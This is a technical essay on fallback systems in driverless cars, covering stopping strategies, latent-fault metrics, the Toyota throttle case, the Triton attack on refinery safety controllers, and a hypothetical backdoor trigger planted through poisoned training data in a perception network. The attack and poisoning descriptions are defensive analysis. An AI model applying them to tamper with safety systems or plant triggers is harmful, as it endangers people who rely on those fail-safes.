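- **Control:** remote staff could advise the car or, in some cases, drive it themselves. Advice leaves the driving decisions with the car, while remote driving needs a fast and reliable connection.

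These abilities would have been useful in several of the incidents. If a police officer could tell a car to move forward 10 meters, an ambulance might get past in seconds. But most of them depend on a working main system. A car that has lost its main computer cannot interpret gestures, and one that has lost its connection cannot receive remote advice. Adding the same abilities to the fallback would make it harder to verify and give it more ways to misinterpret people or follow commands from someone without authority.

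For a car with a serious fault, a simpler solution such as a manual release may be more reliable. In the Austin shooting, first responders moved the robotaxi themselves. A clearly marked release that works without the main computer would help in similar cases, if it were secure against theft and misuse.

The paper's evidence supports its general point but is not enough to estimate how common the problem is. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of incidents is small and that reporting is inconsistent. One incident involved a food delivery robot, not a car. The researchers did not test whether their proposals would have prevented any of the stops.

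They also misdescribe the Cruise crash, writing that the car came to a sudden stop, "which in the end caused more harm". Exponent's timeline shows that the car injured the pedestrian further by moving off after it had stopped. Cruise's remedy was to make the car stay where it was. The crash is therefore an argument for better decisions about when to move, not simply against stopping.

### Stopping in the lane or pulling over

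Cruise's engineers linked the choice of stopping place to what the car could still do. Their scheme, which Exponent's report reproduces, has five degraded states. In the mildest, the car has a harmless fault and keeps working until the end of the day. The other four are:

| State | Remaining ability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| DS2 | Full driving ability, but a tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the current trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
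| DS3 | Reduced performance that puts driving at risk | Pull over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving function | Switch to a secondary function, slow down gradually and steer out of high-risk areas such as intersections |
| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving function | Stop quickly in the lane |

Pulling over demands more of a damaged car than stopping in its lane, so this order is sensible. To stop in its lane, a car needs brakes, some control of its steering and preferably a view of the road ahead. To reach the shoulder, it also has to locate the shoulder and detect whether it is free and whether a cyclist or another car is in the way. After a collision, it has to confirm that nobody is underneath or right beside it.

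The benefit of reaching the shoulder varies just as much. Let *m* be the additional risk of a crash during the longer maneuver, and *T* the number of minutes the car will then stand still. If *l* is the risk per minute of being hit while stopped in the lane and *s* the risk per minute on the shoulder, pulling over is safer when

*m* < (*l* − *s*) × *T*.

Suppose a car will wait 30 minutes for help on a highway, with a risk of 1 in 100,000 per minute in the lane and 1 in a million on the shoulder. Pulling over is worthwhile if the maneuver itself adds a risk of less than about 1 in 3,700. On a slow city street, both risks might be a hundred times lower. The maneuver would have to add a risk of less than about 1 in 370,000, which would be hard for a car with damaged sensors to achieve.

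These numbers are illustrative, and the formula treats all crashes as equally serious. It also omits the harm from blocking a road, which may outweigh everything else if an ambulance is waiting. Still, the formula shows why no single rule suits every road. A fallback for highways needs to be able to reach the shoulder, as Hanselaar and colleagues argue, while one for slow streets can more often stop the vehicle where it is. Faster recovery also leaves less reason to attempt a difficult maneuver, because a stop in the lane is only a sixth as risky if help arrives after five minutes instead of 30.

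In the Cruise crash, staying put was clearly better than moving. The car was already in the outermost lane, so moving would have achieved nothing. Its software had also just registered a collision with something that was not a motor vehicle, so the chance that a person was nearby was far higher than the thresholds in these examples.

Cruise's degraded states did not lead to that choice because they only covered problems the car had detected. On October 2, the car had lost track of a pedestrian but had no record of a malfunction, so it acted as if it were fully able to pull over. A more cautious rule would let the car move after a collision only if it had positive evidence that the space around and under it was clear. Otherwise, the car would stay where it was until a person had checked, either at the scene or through its cameras.

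## Hidden faults in fail-safes and the Toyota throttle case

Cruise's degraded states covered only problems that the car had detected, and a fault in the fallback itself is especially easy to miss. When a main system breaks, the car usually drives badly or stops, but a fault in the fallback is latent, meaning it has no effect until the car needs the fallback, which may be months later.

In Beyerer and colleagues' hydraulic stop, for example, the lock valve stays closed during normal driving. If corrosion jams it shut, the car still steers, accelerates and brakes normally. But if the electronics then fail, the valve cannot open and the car does not brake.

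None of the driverless car recalls described earlier involved a broken backup brake, steering motor or computer. This is only mildly reassuring, because a fault in an unused part seldom causes an incident that would lead to a recall.

### The latent-fault metric

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware faults, such as a cracked solder joint or a worn-out chip. Texas Instruments (2020) lists three for ASIL D, the highest integrity level:

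- **Single-point fault metric:** at least 99%. This measures how well the design copes with faults that could be dangerous on their own.
- **Latent-fault metric:** at least 90%. This measures how few of the remaining faults stay hidden.
- **Hardware failure target:** no more than 10 dangerous failures per billion hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The latent-fault metric is

1 − *λ*<sub>latent</sub>/*λ*<sub>rest</sub>,

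where *λ*<sub>latent</sub> is the rate of faults that stay hidden and could become dangerous in combination with another fault. *λ*<sub>rest</sub> is the rate of all hardware faults except those that are dangerous on their own. If there are 500 of these remaining faults per billion hours and 40 of them stay hidden, the metric is 92%.

A fault is latent only if no test reveals it and the driver does not notice it. A driverless car has no driver to notice a strange noise or a soft brake pedal, so its tests have to detect more faults.

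*Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) explains that the hardware failure target is an average over the operational lifetime. The averaging matters for a fallback because the chance that it is broken grows with every hour since its last test.

### How testing changes the risk

Suppose a main system and a fallback each fail 10⁻⁵ times per hour. The dangerous case is when the main system fails while the fallback is already broken.

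The fallback works immediately after a complete test. After *t* hours, the chance that it has broken is about 10⁻⁵ × *t*. If the car tests it every *T* hours, the average chance is half the value at the end of the interval, so dangerous coincidences occur at a rate of about

10⁻⁵ × (10⁻⁵ × *T*/2) per hour.

If nobody tests the fallback for 8,000 hours, this is 10⁻⁵ × 0.04 = 4 × 10⁻⁷. With a complete test every 10 hours, it is 10⁻⁵ × 0.00005 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

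Real tests are rarely complete. If a test every 10 hours misses 10% of faults, those faults stay hidden for the full 8,000 hours, and the rate is

0.9 × (5 × 10⁻¹⁰) + 0.1 × (4 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

| Testing | Dangerous coincidences per hour | Compared with 10⁻⁸ | Chance per car over 8,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 40 times too high | 1 in 310 |
| Every 10 hours, finds all faults | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 20 times lower | 1 in 250,000 |
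| Every 10 hours, misses 10% of faults | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 times too high | 1 in 3,100 |

In this example, the test's thoroughness matters more than its frequency. A test that finds every fault would meet the target even if the car ran it only every 200 hours, but one that misses 10% of faults would not meet it even if the car ran it every second. A test run every 10 hours has to find about 97.6% of faults. A fallback can therefore satisfy the 90% latent-fault metric while the car as a whole misses the hardware failure target.

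A lifetime of 8,000 hours is realistic for a private car. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, an article from *In Compliance Magazine*, uses 9,500 hours as a typical value. A robotaxi that drives 12 hours a day would reach 8,000 hours in less than two years.

The calculation makes several other assumptions:

- All the failures are random hardware failures, and they occur at a constant rate.
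- The two systems fail independently.
- Every failure of the main system requires the fallback, which does not break during the stop itself.
- Tests cause no damage, and the car does not drive again until someone has repaired any fault they find.
- The faults that the test misses are always the same ones, and no mechanic finds them either.

The most generous assumption is that the two systems fail independently. In the earlier example with 12.5% common-cause failures, shared causes disabled both systems 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, three times the rate for a fallback that is never tested. More testing would not help, because the two systems break at the same time.

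The comparison by Drago and colleagues mostly left out hidden faults, with exceptions such as those in AD-EYE's unchecked fallback.

### A short circuit that a restart could hide

A dispute about Toyota's electronic throttle shows how faults can stay hidden in a mass-produced car. The cars had human drivers, and their fail-safes limited engine power instead of stopping the car by themselves. But like an autonomous vehicle's fallback, these fail-safes did not intervene in normal driving.

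Toyota introduced the system in the Camry with the 2002 model year. It replaced the mechanical linkage between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Sensors measure the pedal's position, and a computer opens the throttle to match. After drivers complained of cars accelerating on their own, Congress asked NHTSA to investigate, and NHTSA brought in engineers from NASA. The engineers published their results in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011).

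The pedal has two sensors that produce different voltages. If the voltages do not match properly, the computer stores a fault code, switches on a warning light and enters a limp-home mode. This mode limits how far the throttle can open and closes it when the driver brakes.

NASA found a tin whisker in a faulty pedal from a customer's car. Tin whiskers are thin crystals that can grow from tin-plated surfaces and conduct electricity. This one had connected the two sensor signals with a resistance of 248 ohms. NASA reproduced the fault in a 2005 Camry and found that the response depended on what happened before and after the short circuit.

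| Situation | Fault code | Response to the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit occurs while driving | Stored | Limp-home mode |
| Driver then restarts the car | Remains stored | Depends on how quickly the driver presses the pedal |
| Short circuit occurs while the car is off, and the driver starts it with the pedal partly pressed | None | Depends on how quickly the driver presses the pedal |
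| Someone disconnects the battery or clears the code | Does not return | Depends on how quickly the driver presses the pedal |

In the last three situations, pressing the pedal quickly activated limp-home mode. Pressing it slowly made the car respond jerkily and allowed full throttle, and braking no longer closed the throttle. A restart could therefore disable part of the fail-safe without repairing the fault.

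One likely reason is that the computer accepts a wider range of voltages after certain faults or a loss of battery power. This helps it relearn the pedal's resting position, but it may also lead it to accept voltages from a damaged pedal.

The short circuit was not enough to make the car accelerate on its own. In every test, the throttle closed when the driver released the pedal, and the brakes worked. The more dangerous case requires a second short circuit, between a sensor signal and the 5-volt supply. If the resistances of both short circuits were in the right range, the signals would look like those of a pressed pedal and no fail-safe would respond. The faulty pedal contained a second whisker, which was growing from a 5-volt terminal but had not reached the signal terminal next to it.

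NASA found no sign of this combination in customers' cars. NHTSA also examined data from 188 Toyotas whose owners had complained, and found no proof that a second fault was causing unintended acceleration. The first fault did occur, however, and starting the car did not always reveal it.

### Fail-safes inside the task they guarded

The software became the main issue in *Bookout v. Toyota*, a lawsuit about a crash involving a 2005 Camry. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) lists Jean Bookout and the estate of Barbara Schwarz among the plaintiffs. One of their experts was software engineer Michael Barr, whose team spent about 18 months examining Toyota's source code.

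Barr's slides for the trial, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe a main processor that ran 24 small programs, called tasks. One task, "Task X", calculated how far the throttle should open, and a second moved the throttle to that position. If a memory error stopped Task X, the second task would keep using the last value it had received, and the accelerator pedal would have no effect.

NASA had described five fail-safe modes, including limp-home modes and shutting off the engine. According to Barr, all five ran inside Task X, so a failure of Task X would disable them as well. Most of the fault codes also depended on Task X.

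The car had two further protections outside Task X, but Barr found gaps in both:

- **Watchdog timer:** the watchdog restarts the processor if the software stops resetting the timer. In the Camry, a routine triggered by the processor's clock did the resetting. It could continue even if most of the tasks had stopped.
- **Monitor chip:** this separate processor had its own software, but most of its throttle checks were useless without Task X because it did not know what the driver wanted. One other check could respond, but only after the driver pressed or released the brake. If the driver was already braking when Task X stopped, the driver had to take their foot completely off the brake before the chip would act.

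A heartbeat like the wheelchair prototype's would have the same weakness if a separate program sent it.

Engineers working on the case tested these claims by stopping tasks in real cars. For 15 of the 24 tasks, no fail-safe reacted in at least one test. The watchdog detected the loss of only one task. In one run, a car with its cruise control set to 109 kilometers per hour accelerated to more than 145, and no fail-safe intervened for 30 seconds.

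These tests are good evidence of what happens after a task stops, but not of how often tasks stop in customers' cars, because the engineers caused the failures themselves.

### Why NASA and Barr reached different conclusions

NASA had considered a similar software failure. Its team searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a way for the main processor to open the throttle by itself without leaving a fault code, and found none. Barr argued that NASA had incomplete or incorrect information about several protections.

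| Subject | NASA's information | Barr's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Error correction protects it | Main processor's memory had no error correction |
| Critical values | Software keeps several copies | Software kept no copy of the target throttle position |
| Stack, the memory for temporary data | 41% full at most, according to Toyota | At least 94% full in the worst case |
| Monitor chip | NASA did not receive its source code | Chip does not detect every failure of the main processor |

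If Barr is right, NASA's software analysis is less reassuring than it seemed. But Barr was an expert for one side in a lawsuit, and confidentiality agreements covered the code, so few outsiders can check his figures. The consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2011) similarly complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how it and NASA had reached their conclusions.

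Other evidence favors Toyota. NASA saw no consistent rise in complaints when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle, but did see one after media coverage. Drivers pressing the wrong pedal are also a known cause of some incidents. The U.S. Department of Transportation named sticking accelerator pedals and pedals trapped by floor mats as the only known causes of dangerous acceleration in Toyotas. Toyota had recalled nearly 8 million vehicles for these two defects.

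Toyota also reported 35 million miles (56 million kilometers) of vehicle testing, but this is weak evidence about such a rare problem. NASA estimated that drivers typically report about one unintended acceleration, from any cause, per 1.4 billion miles. At that rate, we would expect only 0.025 events in Toyota's tests. The cars would probably have completed the tests without an incident even if electronics had caused every reported event.

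When the government published the results in February 2011, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood announced that there was "no electronic-based cause" for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas. NASA's engineers considered the electronics an unlikely cause of large throttle openings, but wrote that a lack of proof did not mean it could not happen.

### What the verdict established

Toyota lost the case and then settled, according to the title of a forum discussion from the time, *After losing verdict, Toyota settles in sudden acceleration case*. A civil jury only has to decide whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. Barr argued that a failure of Task X met this standard. He cited testimony that the driver had been alert and braking, and inspections that had found no mechanical fault or sign of a trapped pedal.

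Barr also acknowledged that he could not identify the specific software defect with complete certainty, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence. The verdict held Toyota responsible for one crash, but it did not identify a particular bug or show how often such failures occur. It also did not contradict NASA, which had never claimed to rule out an electronic cause.

The criticism of the design is better supported than the explanation of the crash, because engineers could test it directly. A fail-safe should not depend on the program it guards. Barr proposed that the monitor chip restart the main processor whenever the driver was braking but the throttle was not closing. He said the existing hardware could do this at no extra cost per car. NASA likewise said that letting the brake override the throttle was a broad defense against electronic, software and mechanical faults. Such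 a check is robust because it does not need to determine why the engine is producing power.

### Ways to find hidden faults

Developers can look for faults in a fallback in several ways, each with its own blind spots.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-test at start-up | Dead processors, damaged memory, missing sensors, low backup battery | Faults that begin during the trip or appear only with heat, vibration or heavy load |
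| Running the fallback continuously and checking its plans | Crashed software, unsafe plans, faulty sensors | Faults in backup brakes, steering or switches that the car is not using |
| Fault injection | A wrong or missing response to a chosen fault | Faults that nobody thought of, and parts that wear out later |
| Scheduled real stop | Faults anywhere between the fallback's sensors and the brakes | Errors that occur only at other speeds or in other traffic or weather |

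A self-test takes little time and few resources, and a car can run one before every trip. The Toyota pedal case shows that a restart should not make the test more lenient or restore abilities the car lost because of a fault. The car should keep a record of the fault until someone repairs it.

Running the fallback continuously, as in Kopetz's architecture, finds many faults within seconds. But the fallback's plan will often differ from the main system's for good reason. If the main system plans to overtake a cyclist, the fallback will plan a stop. Comparing the two plans directly would therefore produce constant false alarms. A more useful check is whether the planned stop is safe, or whether both systems measure the same distance to the cyclist.

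The difficulty with fault injection is choosing which faults to try. Each of the Camry's 24 tasks could be running or stopped, which gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations. Testing one per second would take 194 days for only one driving situation. Engineers also usually inject faults during development, which can show that the design responds correctly, but not that a particular car's backup battery still works three years later.

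A real stop tests the most parts at once, but practice stops in traffic would create the risks described in the previous section. An operator could instead run the test at a depot, with the main system switched off. If *n* stops in a row succeed, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate under those conditions is below about 3/*n*. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each made one test stop per month would complete 12,000 in a year. If all succeeded, the failure rate would probably be below 1 in 4,000. Results from these tests could replace assumed figures such as the 85% success rate in Drago and colleagues' model, although a stop at a depot is easier than one on a highway.

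Combining methods can make up for an incomplete test. In the earlier example, a self-test every 10 hours missed 10% of faults. If a monthly real stop, or one every 360 hours of driving, finds four-fifths of the missed faults, only 2% of all faults stay hidden for the car's lifetime. The rate of dangerous coincidences then falls from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to just under 10⁻⁸ per hour, which meets the target.

### Wrong behavior on working hardware

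The hardest faults to find are *systematic failures*, in which every part works as designed but the design is wrong. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* notes that basic redundancy cannot prevent them. The latent-fault metric does not cover them because it counts only random hardware faults.

A fallback that always pulls over to the right would steer the car toward oncoming vehicles in Britain, where traffic drives on the left. It would still pass every start-up test, because its processor, memory and sensors all work. It would also pass a stopping test in an empty depot, and fault injection might show only that it takes over promptly. A monitor that checked the fallback's plans against the traffic rules would find the error, unless the monitor contained the same mistake.

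The Cruise crash was a real example of wrong behavior on working hardware, and a self-test that morning would have found nothing.

To find such errors, developers have to test what the fallback decides as well as whether it works. They can replay recorded traffic, disable the main system at different moments and check where the fallback would have stopped the car. They can also add rare situations, such as a person lying on the road or a blocked shoulder. These tests still miss situations that nobody has recorded or imagined. The results also hold only if the fallback behaves the same way on the road as in a test, which may not be true if someone has tampered with it.

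## Tampering with a safety controller and the Triton attack

Self-tests and practice stops are designed to find accidental faults. They are less useful against an attacker, who can leave everything they check intact. In 2017, attackers tampered with the safety controllers of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. These controllers were separate from the computers that ran the plant and shut it down if conditions became dangerous. A fallback in a driverless car has much the same task.

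The malware became known as Triton because it targeted Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. Engineers call a set of such controllers a safety instrumented system. According to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), these systems often have several main processors and check themselves for anomalies, so that any failure is predictable. At Petro Rabigh, some of them guarded burners and a sulfur recovery unit. A failure there could release hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous and flammable gas.

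### Two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh

Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which draws on public reports, gives this timeline:

- **By May 2017:** the attackers had access to the company's office network.
- **June 2:** the malware accidentally shut down one safety controller, which halted the refinery. Engineers diagnosed a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after seven days.
- **June and July:** the attackers still had access and tested their programs several times.
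- **August 4, 7:43 p.m.:** six controllers started a safety shutdown. The refinery stood still for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue.

Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the August shutdown, criticized the inquiry into the June shutdown in a talk covered by Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). He said Schneider Electric had blamed a mechanical failure when it should have investigated what had happened in the plant. Schneider Electric replied that its staff had not been on site. It said the plant had sent the main processors to a laboratory in California, and that disconnecting them from power had cleared their memory. The company tested the parts, found no fault and returned them.

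According to both accounts, the engineers examined the equipment without considering an attack. If Schneider Electric is right about the memory, removing the power also erased the evidence, as restarting the car did in the Toyota case.

Six controllers failed together on a Friday evening in August, when nobody had approved any changes to them. Gutmanis and a colleague, Naser Aldossary, described the investigation to the podcaster Jack Rhysider. They found the malware on an engineering workstation, a computer used to program the controllers, and copied it before the attackers deleted it. Managers had already restarted production because the outage was so expensive, so the investigators worked in a running plant whose safety controllers they could not trust.

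### What the malware was for

The attackers probably did not intend either shutdown. In August, the controllers' redundant processors compared their application code, and the comparison failed. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes this failure to bugs in the malware. According to an excerpt published by Security Affairs, FireEye, a security firm the plant hired, had "moderate confidence" that the attacker inadvertently shut the plant down while developing a way to cause physical damage.

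The controllers' built-in check worked, but it caught a mistake by the attackers. Without its bugs, the malware might have stayed hidden until an emergency.

The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the Triton malware was meant to stop the safety system from working while the system appeared to operate normally. The charges against the accused programmer, who worked for a Russian defense research institute, are unproven.

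The conclusion about the attackers' aim rests mainly on what their access would have allowed them to do. Marina Krotofil, who analyzed the malware for FireEye, told Rhysider that investigators had not found the part that would have caused damage. CISA considers it very likely that the attackers had also developed something to disrupt the plant's main control system at the same time, but it has not been found.

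### How the separation failed

Petro Rabigh's safety controllers were separate devices with their own processors and a physical lock. Several weaknesses in design and operation undid this separation:

- **Network boundary:** Gutmanis said the plant had a secure architecture "on paper", but a poorly configured firewall let the attackers move from the office network to the plant's control network.
- **Engineering workstation:** the computer that could reprogram the safety controllers was reachable from other networks.
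- **Key switches:** engineers had left six controllers in programming mode.
- **Controller software:** the controllers contained a vulnerability that the manufacturer did not know about.
- **Responsibility:** an outside security expert, Phil Neray, told Dark Reading that nobody had clearly defined which team had to make sure the protections worked.

To change a safety controller's program, someone had to insert a key into a switch on the controller and turn it to the programming position. According to E&E News, the attackers could overwrite only the controllers in this position. They could not turn a key over a network, so the switch would probably have stopped the attack if engineers had used it properly.

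Rhysider explains why staff may have left the keys in the wrong position. The walk from the control room to a controller took about ten minutes, and an engineer had to make it twice for each change. Every day, operators received an alert about the keys and cleared it. The plant could run normally with the keys in either position, so no one had to move them.

The FBI's recommendations address most of these weaknesses. They include an isolated network for the safety system, engineering workstations that connect to no other network, and regular checks of the physical keys. If other computers need data from the safety system, the FBI recommends a unidirectional gateway, which lets data out but not in.

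### How far the comparison with vehicles goes

The Triton attack shows that a separate safety controller, like any programmable fallback, is only as isolated as the least protected way to change its software. It does not show how likely an attack on a vehicle is, and vehicles differ from refineries in several ways.

A vehicle is easier to protect than a refinery in some ways. A car can restart its fallback before every trip, whereas a refinery may run for years without restarting its controllers. A car can also refuse to drive while its fallback is in programming mode. A similar rule at Petro Rabigh would have revealed immediately that the keys had been left in programming mode.

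Other differences favor the attacker. The Triton malware was made for one controller model and software version, and other plants may use different ones. A robotaxi fleet may contain thousands of identical cars, so an attack that works on one could work on all. An attacker can also buy or rent a car to study, and a parked car has no guards. Engineers at Petro Rabigh were on site to notice that something was wrong, but a robotaxi is usually empty or carrying passengers who know nothing about its fallback.

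A refinery is also simpler to stop than a car. Its safety controllers close valves and shut off burners, while a car's fallback may have to steer through traffic before stopping, which gives an attacker more ways to make the stop dangerous.

### Update and access paths that both systems share

A fallback with its own processor, battery and sensors may still get its software the same way the main system does. The table lists the main paths the two systems share.

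| Shared path | What an attacker could gain | A more separate arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Update server | One false update reaches both systems | Separate servers and release dates |
| Signing keys, which prove that an update is genuine | One stolen key makes false updates for both systems look genuine | Separate keys on separate machines, with different people in charge |
| Supplier | A compromised supplier can alter both systems before delivery | Different suppliers, including for programming tools |
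| Diagnostic access, which mechanics use to test and program the car | One compromised workshop computer can change both systems | A physical switch for the fallback that works only when the car is parked |
| Network gateway, which filters traffic entering the car's internal network | One weakness gives access to both systems | No connection from the gateway to the fallback, or a one-way connection out |

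Attackers have used suppliers' updates before. The Justice Department's announcement covers another alleged campaign, in which Russian intelligence officers hid malware called Havex in genuine software updates for industrial control systems. Through this and other methods, they allegedly installed malware on more than 17,000 devices. Customers infected through the updates had only installed software from a supplier they trusted.

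Signing updates is a sensible protection, but its effectiveness depends on where the keys are stored. CISA notes that later Triconex controllers require signed programs, but that the signing certificates are on the programming workstation. An attacker who controls the workstation could use them to sign a malicious program. Similarly, a carmaker gains little from using separate keys for the main system and the fallback if both are on the same server.

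A one-way connection is also harder to achieve in a car than in a refinery. Safe Halt, for example, needs emergency paths from the main system, so the connection has to let data in. Designers can restrict it to data in a fixed format, reject impossible values, and prevent incoming data from changing the program. These measures protect the software, but an attacker who controls the main system could still send a valid path that leads to a bad stopping place.

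### Three ways to attack a fallback

According to Rhysider, FireEye considered three possible aims for the attack on Petro Rabigh. The attackers might have wanted to trigger a needless shutdown, to let the plant keep running in an unsafe state, or to create the dangerous conditions themselves and let the plant keep running. In a car, an attacker could disable the fallback, change how it stops the car, or make it stop the car when nothing is wrong.

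A disabled fallback has no effect until the main system fails. In a large fleet, this may not take long. Suppose each main system fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour, the rate that Drago and colleagues assumed, and 1,000 cars each drive 12 hours a day. The fleet drives 12,000 hours a day, so we would expect

12,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.12 failures per day,

or about one every eight days. If an attacker had disabled every fallback, each of these failures could leave a moving car without a controlled stop. An attacker who could also make the main systems fail would not have to wait.

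An altered fallback is harder to detect than one that doesn't respond at all. It might brake at 9 meters per second squared instead of 4, so that the driver behind would need a much larger gap, or it might stop in the fast lane when the shoulder is free. A self-test that checks only whether the fallback takes over would miss such changes, just as it would miss a design error.

An attacker may be able to provoke needless stops without changing the fallback, because a fail-safe design stops when signals are missing or suspicious. The wheelchair prototype's timer, for example, would react the same way to a loose cable and to deliberate interference. A command that lets remote staff stop the whole fleet would be an even more attractive target, since many cars stopping together can block a neighborhood.

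A longer timeout would make a car harder to provoke, but also slower to respond to a real failure.

A limit on fleet-wide commands avoids this drawback because each car keeps its own quick response. For example, the operator's system could let remote staff stop no more than ten cars per minute without a second person's approval. An attacker with one stolen account would then need 100 minutes to stop 1,000 cars, which would give the operator time to notice. But in a real emergency, such as a dangerous software error, the operator would have to find the second person before it could stop the fleet quickly.

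### What UN Regulations 155 and 156 require

Two United Nations regulations cover cybersecurity and software updates in road vehicles. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system, a set of processes for finding and reducing the risk of attacks. The system must cover each vehicle type through development, production and the years afterward, until no vehicles of that type are left in use.

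The manufacturer also has to:

- assess the risks to each vehicle type and put proportionate protections in place
- identify and manage risks from suppliers
- keep monitoring vehicles for attacks after their first registration
- respond to threats and vulnerabilities within "a reasonable timeframe"
- record data that helps investigators analyze attempted or successful attacks

The approval authority checks the manufacturer's documents and tests a vehicle to confirm that it has the documented protections. It must refuse approval if, for example, the manufacturer has not tested the protections sufficiently. The certificate for the management system is valid for no more than three years.

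Several of these duties address problems seen at Petro Rabigh. Testing a vehicle can reveal that a documented protection is not in place. The duty to record data matters for a fallback because the evidence should survive a loss of power. However, the authority tests only a sample of the protections, focusing on risks rated high in the assessment. If the manufacturer underestimates the risk of tampering with the fallback, the authority may do little to test the protections against it.

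UN Regulation No. 155 covers cyber security, and No. 156 covers software updates. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that both are based on audits. Manufacturers submit their management systems for assessment, and the agency, which approves vehicles in Britain, also conducts interviews. For a fallback, the useful questions are who can release an update, where the signing keys are, and whether the same person can change the main system and the fallback on the same day.

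In the European Union, the cybersecurity rules have applied to new types of cars, buses and trucks since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024.

### Planted triggers in a learned fallback

Some second driving systems, including Zoox's collision avoidance system and the sensor channels in BMW's framework, contain neural networks. This gives an attacker another way to tamper with the system, because altering the training data can change a network's behavior without changing the program that runs it.

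Suppose a network learns to detect obstacles from labeled photographs. An attacker adds some photographs of stopped cars with a particular yellow sticker and labels the road ahead as clear. The network may learn to detect stopped cars unless they carry the sticker. Researchers call the sticker a trigger and the hidden behavior a backdoor.

Ordinary tests would probably miss tampering that takes effect only when a trigger appears in a camera image. If something resembling the trigger appears by chance in one of every billion images, a test with 10 million images has only about a 1% chance of including it. Even if it did appear, one error among millions of images could look like a normal mistake.

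Test stops at a depot are much weaker evidence against a trigger than against worn-out hardware, because an attacker can choose a condition that the tests do not contain. The sticker example is hypothetical and doesn't show how easily someone could plant a trigger in a real driving system.

Comparing software's digital fingerprint, called a hash, with a trusted record can reveal whether the software has been altered. Changing even one number in a neural network changes its hash. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) proposes regular checks of this kind for network weights and configuration files. If a check finds a change, the vehicle switches to a verified backup module. The paper reports that, in tests on a small research vehicle called the QCar, its methods detected altered perception software and attacks that blinded the depth camera.

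A hash check works well against changes made after someone records the trusted hash. If the trigger was already in the training data, the trusted hash belongs to the network with the backdoor, and every later check will pass. The verified backup would have the same problem if it was trained on the same data.

Tsai and colleagues also use a detector that scores how abnormal each driving event is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. This could catch some effects of a trigger, such as the sudden disappearance of a car that the camera had been tracking. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks, but it also produces more false alarms and makes it easier for an attacker to provoke a stop.

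BMW's independent training datasets also limit the damage, because two uncompromised channels can outvote one with a trigger. This protection is weaker if the same company labels all the data.

### Comparing the defenses

| Defense | Disabled fallback | Altered stop | Provoked stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, non-learned logic | Little help | No training data to manipulate; changes are easier to find | Little help |
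| Separate keys and suppliers | Blocks attacks through the main system's update path | Blocks attacks through the main system's update path | Little help |
| Read-only memory | Blocks permanent changes to the software | Blocks permanent changes to the software | No help |
| Independent checking | Detects a missing response | Detects altered files or unsafe plans | May recognize a false alarm, but may also reject a real one |

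Most of these defenses protect the fallback's software. They do little against provoked stops, in which the fallback works exactly as its designers intended.

Fixed logic is the strongest protection against planted triggers, but it does not prevent tampering by itself. Triton changed the controllers' software directly, and no learned model was involved. An attacker who can replace a fallback controller's program can do so whether that program is simple or complicated.

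Separate keys and suppliers make it less likely that one attack reaches both systems. If an attacker has a 1% chance per year of compromising any one supplier, and one supplier provides both systems, the chance that both are compromised is 1%. With two suppliers and independent attacks, that chance falls to 0.01%, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 2%. The second supplier is therefore worthwhile only if the car can detect that one system has changed and use the other to stop safely.

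Read-only memory keeps anyone from replacing the stored program over a network. It does not fully protect the program while it runs, because computers often copy programs into working memory. According to the FBI, Triton changed the software in the controllers' working memory. Restarting from read-only memory would remove such a change, so a car that restarts its fallback before each trip limits how long a change can last. But an attacker who still has access may be able to make the change again during the next trip.

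A small separate chip can independently check the fallback's software against a trusted hash before each trip. The chip must not receive updates through the same path as the fallback, or an attacker could change the software and the trusted hash together. Kopetz's monitor checks what the fallback plans to do, so it can catch an altered stopping maneuver even if the attacker has bypassed the hash check.

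As a defense, Tsai and colleagues also propose that the vehicle periodically change its software, communication channels and settings so that attackers cannot rely on a fixed target. This suits a main system with several interchangeable modules better than a simple fallback, because engineers would have to verify every configuration of the fallback.

### Repairing a fallback that is hard to alter

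The barriers that keep attackers out of a safety controller also slow repairs to it. Schneider Electric fixed the vulnerability in June 2018, about ten months after the August 2017 shutdown. In March 2022, the FBI warned that older versions were still in use and vulnerable to a similar attack. *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019) had already reported that the same attacker had broken into another facility, so the delay was a real risk.

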